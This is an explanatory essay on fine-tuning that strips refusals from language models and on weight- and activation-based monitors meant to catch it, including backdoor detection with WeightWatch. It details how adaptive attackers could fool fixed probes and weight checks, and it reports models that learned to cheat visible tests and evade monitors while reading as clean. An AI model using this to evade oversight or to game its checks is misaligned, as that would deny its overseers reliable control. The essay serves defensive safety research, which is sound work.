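# Adaptive Attackers and the Monitors That Watch a Model's Weights and Activations

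## Fine-tuning, safeguards and two kinds of monitor

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on new data. Companies use it to make a general chat model better at one job, such as answering insurance questions or writing in a house style. The original models usually have safeguards, which are trained behaviours that limit what they will do. The most familiar is refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can weaken or remove safeguards, deliberately or by accident. Researchers have therefore built monitors that check for this in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the numbers it computes while it runs).

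An attacker who knows about such a monitor may try to choose training data, or a training procedure, that doesn't trigger it. People disagree about how often this would work. Some think any fixed monitor fails once someone optimises against it. Others think it is hard to remove safeguards without leaving traces in the weights, or that defenders can keep detecting these attacks by using things they know or see that the attacker cannot.

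### Weights, updates and adapters

A language model is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a vector of typically thousands of numbers for each token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer.

In the common form of fine-tuning, which OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes, the customer provides prompts together with correct responses. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. Written out, it minimises

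L(θ) = −average of log π_θ(y | x)

where θ stands for all the weights, x for a prompt, y for the desired response, and π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model assigns to that response. The algorithm works in small steps. For each batch of examples it calculates which way each weight should move to lower L, and moves it a little that way. Nothing in L mentions refusals, so unless the training data contain some, the algorithm has no reason to preserve them.

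Each weight matrix in the model has a weight update, ΔW = W_after − W_before. For an input activation a, fine-tuning changes a layer's output by ΔW·a.

A full update to a weight matrix has as many entries as the matrix. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small add-on that stores the update as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the full update has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and together they have about 131,000 entries. This smaller update can act along at most 16 directions.

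### Losing refusals, on purpose or not

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM, was an early demonstration that fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards. According to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, the researchers undid those of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. They also found that harmless, widely used datasets weaken safeguards, though less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists later deliberate cases: Yang and colleagues needed 100 malicious examples and kept the model's other abilities intact, and Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340.

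Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards substantially by accident. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples. The share of dangerous requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With a LoRA adapter, the share was 2.4% after training on 100 examples and 44.8% after training on 5,000. The full-weight run also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a customer would probably have noticed. The 5,000-example LoRA run is the more realistic warning because it lowered the MMLU score by only about three points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems also weakened refusals substantially in two models, though less than training on harmful data did.

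The cause of this is not settled. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several candidate explanations, including that safety training mostly shapes the first few words of an answer and that its effects sit in a sparse set of weights. Another is that a few unusual examples push the weights directly against the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. Harmful answers still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, so conflict worsens the damage but is not necessary for it.

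Their explanation is that the model still registers a request as harmful, but its last layers stop turning that into a refusal. When they decoded the intermediate layers, they found that refusal words still gained strength from layer to layer, but less than compliance words did. Ten safety examples were then enough to bring harmful answers back to 0%, which would be unlikely if training had erased the underlying knowledge. They also copied the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one and recovered 96.9% of the refusal signal. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer's activation almost entirely determines the next word.

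*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes the same split in models that take audio as input. Fine-tuning suppressed refusal but left the detection of harm in place. If the split is general, a monitor that tracks whether the model recognises harm could keep working after the refusals have gone, while one that tracks whether the model is about to refuse should detect the change.

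### Checking the weights on submission

A weight-geometry monitor judges a fine-tuned model by the size, shape or direction of its weight update. It acts when somebody submits a model or an adapter, before anyone runs it. Size is the simplest of these: square every entry of ΔW, add up the squares and take the root. Shape and direction require the singular value decomposition, which splits the update into separate channels:

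ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The matrix takes the part of an input that lies along v₁, multiplies it by σ₁ and outputs it along u₁, and the other terms work the same way. The u's and v's are the singular vectors, the directions along which the matrix acts, and the σ's give the strength of each pair. Some monitors look mainly at how strength is spread across the pairs. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectral detector of this kind, built to find backdoors (behaviour planted in training that appears only when a secret trigger is present).

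For direction the usual measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths:

cos(r, d) = (r · d) / (‖r‖ ‖d‖)

Here r · d means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the products, and ‖r‖ is the length of r. As an invented example, suppose a monitor stores a reference direction r = (1, 2, 2), taken from earlier models that had lost their refusals. Someone submits an adapter whose strongest direction is d = (2, 1, 2).

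- r · d = 1×2 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 8
- ‖r‖ = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and ‖d‖ = √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3
- cos(r, d) = 8 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89

A monitor that flags scores above 0.8 would flag this adapter. An adapter with direction (2, −2, 1) would score (2 − 4 + 2)/9 = 0 and pass. Doubling d to (4, 2, 4) leaves the score at 0.89 because the length cancels, so the monitor needs a separate check for size. The threshold could be lower at real scale, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, and even 0.2 would be remarkable.

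*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a monitor that checks activations against directions taken from the weights. The monitor takes the 20 strongest singular vectors from each of two matrices per layer and computes their cosines with the activations while the model runs. It records the range of cosines that ordinary traffic produces and flags an input if any token falls outside that range.

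### Probing activations while the model runs

A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. It runs during use, on each prompt or response. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in its Gemini models. Low cost is a large part of probes' appeal. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost nothing to the cost, whereas having a second language model read every conversation can double it.

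To build a linear probe, developers collect activations from prompts that they have labelled harmful or harmless, and fit a weight vector w and an offset b. The score for an activation h is w·h + b. A standard function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, and the monitor raises an alarm above a chosen threshold. (For a whole prompt, the simplest version averages the scores over all tokens.)

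If w = (0.5, −1, 2), b = −2 and the activation is h = (2, 1, 2), the score is 1 − 1 + 4 − 2 = 2, and σ(2) ≈ 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm goes off. Unlike the cosine check, this score depends on the length of h, so doubling h raises the score from 2 to 6.

If fine-tuning shifts the activation for the same prompt to (2, 2, 1), the score becomes 1 − 2 + 2 − 2 = −1. Since σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, the alarm does not go off. The prompt is as harmful as before, but w and b were fitted to the old model's activations. A fixed probe is one that developers train only once. A refitted probe is one that they train again on the changed model's activations, which may or may not restore the alarm.

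### Counting a monitor's errors

Both kinds of monitor produce a score and flag a case when its score crosses a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and the evasion rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. The evasion rate means little unless it is reported with the false-positive rate, because a monitor that flags everything misses nothing. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) follow the usual practice of setting the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of a set of harmless cases, then keeping it fixed for every attack they test.

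AUC (also AUROC) measures a monitor's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is about 0.83.

A monitor can have a good AUC and still be close to useless in practice, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including those with false-positive rates too high for any provider to accept. On one family of attack prompts, an ordinary probe that Aremu and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.87 but missed 86% of the harmful responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

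AUC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate can rank monitors in opposite orders. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had a language model investigate fine-tuning jobs using different sets of tools. The full set caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a 1% false-positive rate, with an AUC of 0.811. A smaller set had a higher AUC, 0.865, but caught 47.7% at the same false-positive rate. These figures are rough because each set was used in only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to one false alarm.

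Even a 1% false positive rate can make most alarms false when attacks are rare. If one job in a thousand is harmful, then out of 100,000 jobs, a monitor with those rates would catch 56 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 999 harmless ones, so about one alarm in twenty would be real.

Accidental damage also makes "harmless" ambiguous. If a customer uploads innocent data and the resulting model no longer refuses harmful requests, a flag correctly identifies an unsafe model but wrongly implicates the customer. Egler and colleagues attribute some of their auditor's errors to real, unintended weaknesses it found in models they had counted as harmless. A false-positive rate therefore depends on whether the evaluators labelled their cases by intent or by outcome.

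### Who controls the training

What an attacker can do to a monitor depends first on how much of the training the attacker controls.

A customer of a fine-tuning service controls little of the training. According to OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the customer chooses a training file, one of three training methods, and a few settings such as the batch size, a multiplier on the step size and the number of passes through the data. For one of the methods, reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer also supplies a grader, which is a rule or model that scores answers. The provider runs the training and holds the data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. Since it also hosts the fine-tuned model, it could apply a weight check before deployment and a probe afterwards.

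Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o and related models, describes one check of the training data for harmful content and another of the finished model's answers. Both checks examine text, not weights or activations.

OpenAI, one of the largest providers, is also closing this route. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

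A publisher of open weights controls the whole fine-tuning procedure, including the data, the starting model, the loss function and the number of attempts, and can also edit the weights directly. The defender, perhaps a repository that hosts thousands of adapters, receives only the finished file. The defender can still check the weights if it has the original model for comparison, or if the file is a LoRA adapter, which already contains the weight update. A probe helps only if the people who download the model choose to run one.

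Some services fall in between. With Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the customer writes the loss function and training loop and runs the loop on an ordinary computer, while the company does the heavy computation on its own GPUs. Tinker offers only LoRA training, and customers may download the finished weights. They have most of a publisher's freedom, but the provider still sees the update before they download it. After that, the provider's probes can't monitor the downloaded copy.

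Pressure on a monitor can also arise without an attacker. Suppose a developer adds a probe's score to the training loss to penalise bad behaviour. Training can lower the penalty by stopping the behaviour, or by shifting the activations to a region where the probe no longer detects it, and nothing in the loss favours the first outcome. Selection creates a milder form of this pressure when a developer trains several models without the penalty and keeps the one the monitor flags least.

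Ordinary fine-tuning is milder still, because its training objective doesn't favour low probe readings. Activations may still drift away from those a fixed probe was trained on, as in the worked example above. The accidental losses that Guo and colleagues measured make such drift plausible, since fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples drastically changed the model's behaviour. But they didn't train a probe, and they found that the refusal signal survives, which is some reason to expect that parts of what a probe reads would survive too.

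### What makes an attack adaptive

Loosely, an adaptive attacker is anyone who uses knowledge of the monitor to design the attack. Aremu and colleagues give a stricter definition. Let {D_k} be a family of monitors that share a method but differ in some detail k, such as a secret key or the random starting point of a probe's training. An attack algorithm is adaptive to the family if it queries some member D_k′ and uses the returned score or decision to generate or select the attack. It is non-adaptive if it constructs the attack independently of every member's output. They wrote this definition with prompts in mind, but it also applies to fine-tuning if the "attack" is a dataset, a choice of settings or a set of weights.

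An attacker who knows the method but cannot query the deployed monitor (the "no-box" case) can build a copy and attack that instead. With black-box access, the attacker can query the deployed monitor directly. A copy is more useful to the attacker the better it predicts the deployed monitor's output. If the monitor is public and has no random element, the copy is exact. Secret-key monitors are meant to make copies predict the original poorly.

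Knowledge of a monitor alone does not make an attacker adaptive under the strict definition. Someone who reads about a weight check and changes the training data on a hunch is still non-adaptive. A monitor that withstands such informed guesses has not yet been tested against an attacker who measures their progress against it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues say they assume an attacker who does not adapt to their detector, unless they state otherwise.

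The definition doesn't depend on intent either. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one that triggers the probe least has used a monitor's output to select a set of weights. Formally, this is the same procedure as an adaptive attack, even if the developer only wanted a safer model.

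## The view that a fixed monitor fails once someone optimises against it

The case for this view starts with image classification, where researchers have been breaking each other's defences for more than a decade. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Getting classifiers to label these images correctly was hard, so by 2017 many researchers were trying to detect and reject them instead. Their detectors, much like a fine-tuning monitor, had to separate tampered cases from ordinary ones by some measurable difference.

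### What happened to the image detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of ten kinds of object). They considered an attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists, one who knows its design but has no access to the trained detector, and one who knows everything about it.

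None of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested withstood the fully informed attacker. They measured protection by how much more the attacker had to alter an image. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on the simpler images. Six also did much worse against an attacker who didn't know about them than their designers had expected, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks.

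Three of the detectors read the classifier's internal activations, as probes do. One was a small network attached to an intermediate layer. It caught 99% of the images from simple attacks, but only 81% from a stronger attack not designed to evade it, while flagging 28% of ordinary images. A fully informed attacker evaded it with alterations about a third larger than before but still invisible. Another detector, the closest of the ten to a linear probe, flagged more than 90% of ordinary images when Carlini and Wagner trained it to catch the stronger attack. The third measured how typical an image's activations were of its supposed class. By that measure, 80% of the altered images on CIFAR-10 were more typical than the originals.

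Another detector worked on MNIST for a reason its designers had not noticed. The border pixels of MNIST digits are almost always blank, and the attacks happened to alter them. This difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such borders. A monitor for fine-tuning could have the same weakness if it responds to a by-product of the attacks its designers collected rather than to the loss of safeguards.

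Carlini and Wagner called only one of the ten detectors "not completely broken". It ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged images whose label kept changing. Their first informed attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images. A revised attack succeeded 98% of the time, though on CIFAR-10 it needed alterations about five times as large as those that fool an undefended classifier.

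In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. The defences' developers claimed that all nine resisted attackers with full access. Most of the defences tried to make the classifier itself more reliable. Attackers usually search for adversarial examples by following the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences disrupted the gradient, sometimes unintentionally, so standard attacks failed even though images that fooled the classifier still existed. Attacks adapted to each defence defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

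The claims made for the other two defences held up. Both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the better one still labelled 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. So a fixed defence can survive a determined attack, though these two gave only partial protection.

Researchers concluded that a defence must be tested against attacks designed after it is complete, by someone who knows how it works. Such tests proved hard to do well. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past thirteen more defences whose designers had tried to run them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe even the simplest version of the defence problem, in which an attacker may change each pixel only slightly, as "largely unsolved".

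Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there is none. This asymmetry helps to explain this record, and it is worse for a fixed monitor because the defender chooses first and the attacker can take as long as they like to respond.

### Many models, one reading

The general argument applies beyond images. A language model has billions of weights, and a monitor reduces them to a few numbers, so many different models must produce the same numbers. An attacker can use optimisation to search those models for one that also does what the attacker wants.

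Linear algebra gives a rough estimate of how much room an attacker has to change a model's weights without changing a monitor's readings. Suppose a model has N weights and a monitor produces k readings that vary smoothly with them. A small change δ to the weights changes the readings by approximately J·δ, where J is a matrix with k rows and N columns. Requiring J·δ = 0 imposes at most k constraints on N unknowns, so at least N − k independent directions leave every reading unchanged, to a first approximation. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which is detailed by the standards of the field, would follow 1,280 directions in a model with 32 layers. If that model has 8 billion weights, 1,280 constraints leave almost all directions of weight change free.

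Adding more monitors increases k, but not by nearly enough to change this. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested the idea on images and found that combinations of weak detectors gave little more protection than the individual detectors did.

Counting directions does not prove that any of these models is unsafe, however. If a monitor could report the share of all possible dangerous requests that a model would answer, it would compress the model into a single number, but a reading of zero would still guarantee that the model was safe in that respect. Compression is a weakness because of the gap between what a monitor measures and the behaviour its designers care about. Real monitors have some gap, since size, direction and activation patterns are all indirect signs of lost safeguards. The argument holds only if the gap is large enough that a model the attacker would want could pass the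 monitor.

Some evidence suggests that gaps of this kind are common. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) discusses what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the same data equally well but process them in substantially different ways. If this also holds for harmful behaviour, an attacker isn't limited to one set of internal patterns.

A more direct example is centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score for comparing neural networks that condenses the similarity of two sets of activations into one number. Researchers have adjusted the activations at several layers to produce CKA values chosen in advance, while barely changing the network's behaviour, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). In another experiment the survey describes, CKA still indicated high similarity after a model's accuracy had dropped by more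 than 15 percent. One likely reason is that CKA fails to detect changes outside the ten directions in which the activations vary most, as *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports. Nobody designed CKA as a safety monitor, though, and a better-chosen score might be harder to manipulate.

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found that very different language models produced the same monitor reading. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write short programs and rewarded it for passing a visible test. The model could cheat by writing a program that simply returned the answer to that test. To discourage this, they reduced the reward when a monitor estimated that the model had settled on its final answer early in its reasoning. They tested two versions of the monitor, with three runs of each that differed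 only in random seed.

The median reading was exactly zero at the end of all six runs, although between 9% and 16% of the model's answers were cheats in three runs and between 88% and 94% were in the other three. Someone looking only at the reading could not have told the two groups apart. The monitor used the model's reasoning, not its weights or activations, and Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their penalty made a zero reading easy to reach, so the result doesn't show how often a weight check or a probe would be fooled. But nobody was trying to fool this monitor, and an attacker would have deliberately picked one of the runs with more cheating.

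Earlier studies that Zhou and Tao review found that language models can also learn to evade activation probes under optimisation while keeping the behaviour the probes were meant to catch.

### Goodhart's law, and where it stops

People often summarise this argument as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats Manheim and Garrabrant's division of the law into four mechanisms, two of which matter most here. In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between a measure and a goal holds at ordinary values but breaks down at extreme ones. In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the measure.

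The extremal kind of failure gives little warning, because a measure can look reliable under weak optimisation and then fail when stronger optimisation reaches unfamiliar cases. Fine-tuned models collected from the internet have been subject to almost no optimisation against a monitor, so a monitor's good performance on them is poor evidence that it would withstand an attacker.

Mathematical treatments show that the law is a tendency with exceptions. Suppose the measured score is M = G + ξ, where G is the thing one actually wants (here, safety) and ξ is the error, and someone keeps only the models with the highest M. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), if extreme values of G are more common than extreme errors, a very high M usually reflects real safety, and optimisation remains useful. If extreme errors are more common, further optimisation gains nothing, and in the worst case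 it reduces G. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the outcome depends on how G and ξ are related, and suggests that combining several measures could help.

These exceptions are somewhat reassuring for a developer who trains several models and keeps the one that scores highest on a monitor. They are much less reassuring against an attacker, who wants low G as well as high M and so discards the safe models and looks for a large error. Even if such errors are rare, the attacker needs to find only one. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* leaves adversaries out of its analysis, which may also be why combining measures looks promising there, even though combining detectors did so little against people attacking image classifiers.

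### What has to be true for the attacker to succeed

For the argument to work against a particular fine-tuning monitor, three things have to be true:

1. The attacker can evaluate the monitor, or approximate it well enough to guide a search.
2. At least one model is both unsafe and quiet, meaning that it does what the attacker wants without triggering the monitor.
3. Training can reach such a model at a cost that the attacker is willing to bear.

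The image results give the strongest evidence that an attacker can fool a detector without access to it. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the activation-reading detector described above, each on a separate half of the data, and attacked the second while seeing only the first. On MNIST, 84% of the images that fooled the first copy also fooled the second, and slightly larger alterations raised this to 98%. Detectors of AI-generated pictures have the same problem. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites work by Carlini and Farid in which attackers who had only a substitute detector reduced the real one's AUC from 0.95 to 0.22, so that it tended to rate fakes as more genuine than real photographs.

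In both cases the attackers' copy did a similar job to the original, and Carlini and Wagner's attacker also knew how the defender had trained the original. A provider that kept its method secret would make copying harder, but how much harder would have to be tested.

It is much less certain that there is an unsafe model the monitor would miss. For images, there is a mathematical reason to expect that adversarial examples can evade a detector. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a reliable detector could also build a reliable classifier, which researchers have tried and failed to do for years.

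The proof assumes a detector that accepts an original image and labels it correctly, and that either flags or correctly labels every altered version within some distance ε. Given a version altered by at most ε/2, a new classifier searches within ε/2 of it for any image that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that image. At least one such image exists, because the original is that close. Any image the search finds lies within ε of the original, so the detector must label it correctly. The new classifier therefore resists alterations of up to ε/2, though the search could take impractically long.

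Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. The claims made for twelve implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One, for instance, implied 75% accuracy at a level of alteration where the best known classifier reached 30%. It is more likely that the claims were wrong, especially as most of the 14 detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks.

The proof does not carry over to fine-tuned models. It relies on every image near the original having the same correct label, since a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. But a small change to a model's weights can make a safe model unsafe, so the correct label can differ between neighbouring models, and the proof does not rule out a reliable detector of unsafe ones. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. Models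 that have lost their safeguards might have such a property, since a model that has stopped refusing must differ from the original in something that affects its answers.

Evading a monitor also has different drawbacks for someone fine-tuning a model than for someone altering an image. The image attacker mainly has to accept visible changes to the picture, and most of the ten detectors barely increased the changes needed. Someone fine-tuning a model has to carry out training runs, some of which fail, and may damage the model's abilities. Rando and colleagues note that attackers on language models don't have to preserve general abilities as long as they obtain the harmful information they want, so some will tolerate a good deal of damage. Others will not, because a much less capable model is of little use for a difficult project.

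The difficulty of an attack can also be temporary. The seven defences that disrupted the gradient looked hard to attack until somebody tried a different method. A monitor may likewise have survived every known attack because few or no unsafe models can avoid triggering it, or because its testers used poor search methods, and the test results alone are not enough to tell which.

### Pixels, training data and weights

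Defenders can reply that image attackers have unusual freedom. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the attacker can set each one directly, calculate the effect and try again. A customer of a fine-tuning service can affect the weights only through training examples and a few settings. Most of the N − k directions in the argument above may be impossible to reach this way. An unsafe model that doesn't trigger the monitor could exist even if no dataset leads to it, or none that the customer could find.

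Research on prompts gives this reply some support. Rando and colleagues explain that text comes in discrete units, so an attacker cannot adjust a word slightly in a helpful direction, as they can with a pixel. Gradient-based searches over prompts are so inefficient that they come close to random search, and people still find better attacks by hand. Searching over training data should be harder still, because the customer has to anticipate the result of an entire training run. But if automated searches are weak, surviving one is little evidence that a monitor is robust, and skilled people may still defeat it.

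The customer's limited control is therefore a real obstacle, though it is uncertain how much protection it provides, and the image results are not a forecast for hosted fine-tuning services. Someone who publishes open weights does not face this obstacle. They can adjust the weights as freely as an image attacker adjusts pixels, and there are far more weights than pixels. Rando and colleagues call an attacker who can change both the input and the model strictly more powerful than one who can change only the input. In the image experiments, the classifier and the detector stayed fixed while the picture changed. Someone with full control over fine-tuning can also reshape the activations that a probe reads. If they have a copy of the monitor, the main thing that could still stop them is that there may be no model that is unsafe, does not trigger the monitor and is good enough to be worth having.

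## The view that removing safeguards leaves traces in the weights

Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing always changes its weights. People who think safeguards are hard to remove without detection therefore doubt that many unsafe models, or any, could pass a good check of those weights.

The view depends on the claim that removing safeguards changes the weights in a way a defender can recognise without knowing how the model was trained. Detecting a change in the weights is not enough, because harmless fine-tuning changes them too.

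### Why training should leave a direction behind

Zhong and Raghunathan work through the simplest case, in which a matrix W receives the same input a at every training step. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at the first step, g₂ the gradient at the second, and so on, and let η be the step size. Each step subtracts η·g·aᵀ from W, so after T steps

ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)aᵀ

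This update has only one pair of singular vectors, however long training lasts. It responds to inputs that resemble a by shifting the output along the sum of the g's.

Real training data contain varied examples, so real updates have many pairs. But if the harmful examples share a feature, such as a trigger phrase, its contribution should build up from step to step while unrelated contributions partly cancel. The shared feature would then be among the strongest pairs. This is a reasonable expectation, but the derivation does not prove it.

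Zhong and Raghunathan also cite a 2024 finding by Jain and colleagues that safety training changes activations most along the strongest singular vectors of the weight update. If safety training installs refusals along a few strong directions, training that removes refusals may also act along a few strong directions.

### How WeightWatch works

Zhong and Raghunathan built their monitor, WeightWatch, on this idea. It works in four steps:

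1. Subtract the original weights to get ΔW for two matrices in each layer. One produces the output of the layer's attention block, and the other produces the output of its feed-forward block (the MLP). Both outputs feed directly into the activation that passes to the next layer.
2. Take the 20 strongest output directions (the u's) from each matrix, which gives 40 per layer. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers for numerical stability, so a model with 32 layers has 29 monitored layers and 1,160 directions.
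3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For every token, compute the cosine similarity between its activation and each direction, and store the lowest and highest values seen. The user's tokens and the assistant's tokens have separate ranges.
4. In use, flag an input if any token falls outside a stored range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

Suppose that, after step 3, the cosines for one direction run from −0.12 to 0.15. A token with a cosine of 0.31 would raise an alarm, but one at 0.155 would not, because it is within the margin.

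The defender needs the original model but no examples of attacks, which is an advantage when nobody knows the trigger. In a case study of one backdoored model, principal component analysis (a standard way of finding the main patterns in activations) separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts when it had 313 triggered examples, but failed when it had ten. A single direction taken from the weights separated them cleanly without any triggered examples.

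The monitor is much less reliable without access to the original model. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the fine-tuned weights directly, without subtracting the original weights, it still caught every use of the trigger in two of five backdoored models but did no better than chance in another.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses the same matrices and singular vectors to look for backdoors, notes that the WeightWatch monitor scores inputs, not models. A repository therefore could not use this monitor to reject a submitted adapter without running the adapter.

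### The false-positive bound

WeightWatch's false alarm rate has a mathematical limit. If step 3 calibrates on n − 1 conversations and a new one comes from the same mix, each of the n conversations is equally likely to contain the highest cosine with a given direction. The new one therefore sets a record high with probability 1/n and a record low with probability 1/n, so the chance of a false alarm from that direction is at most 2/n.

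With t directions, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances:

P(false alarm) ≤ 2t/n

In the backdoor experiments, t was 1,160 and n was about 50,000, which gives 2,320/50,000, or about 5%. The separate ranges for user and assistant tokens could double this figure. Zhong and Raghunathan measured much lower rates on ordinary conversations, with averages between 0.2% and 0.7% depending on the type of backdoor.

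The gap is probably mainly because the bound counts every broken record separately, whereas one odd conversation can break many at once. A chat in a rare language, for example, might set new highs in dozens of directions but would cause only one false alarm. If the records were independent, the rate would still be about 4.5%, so independence cannot explain the gap. The margin of 0.01 also contributes to the gap, because records broken by less than that don't count.

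The bound does predict how the rate changes with more data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the measured rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan plot it beside the curves 200/n and 500/n, which equal 0.4% and 1% at 50,000 conversations.

The guarantee applies only while new traffic resembles the calibration traffic. On 1,000 prompts from a different public collection, false positives reached 1.3% for one model. No matching guarantee covers missed attacks. Every false alarm also widens a range, which makes the monitor slightly less sensitive.

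### What WeightWatch caught

Most of the tests used versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present, so the trigger in effect switches off a safeguard. The other tests used models that had undergone unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove a model's knowledge of a topic. In those tests, the monitor had to flag questions about that topic.

| Fine-tuning | What the monitor had to flag | Flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
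|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four trigger designs | Trigger | 100% for each | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, any one of three trigger words | Trigger | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| All weights, one phrase or two together | Trigger | 100% for each | 0.56–0.59% |
| All weights, either of two phrases | Trigger | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | Trigger | 99.81% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | Topic | 91.00% | 1.79% |
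| Unlearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Topic | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Unlearning of harmful content | Topic | 95.42% | 0.90% |

These are strong results for a monitor that has never seen an attack. Some traces also appeared before the backdoors worked reliably. In the models with all weights trained, the backdoors took about 250 training steps to become reliable, but at step 100 the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt for two of the three trigger designs.

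The direction in which fine-tuning moves a model's activations seems to matter more than the distance. On the five models with poisoned feedback, Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a simpler monitor that measured only the distance. At a 2% false-positive rate, it caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, while WeightWatch caught at least 98.7%. The same training had taught these models both to refuse and to obey the trigger, and distance alone can't distinguish these two changes.

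Two of the three trigger words behind the 66.67% result were "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan believe that these words had therefore already widened the normal ranges. When they repeated the test with three rare trigger words, the share of attacks caught before the model began its answer rose from 27% to 53%. But the share caught by the end of the answer rose only to 69.7%, so common words can't fully explain the result.

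Changing the training data also shifted the detection rate, by as much as 44 percentage points, although nobody was trying to avoid detection. In an earlier version of the experiments that trained all the weights, the monitor caught 56% of attacks that needed two phrases together and 73% of those that needed either of two. After Zhong and Raghunathan rebuilt the training data, it caught 100% and 93%. The earlier data had left the models partly incoherent, so an attacker might not have wanted them.

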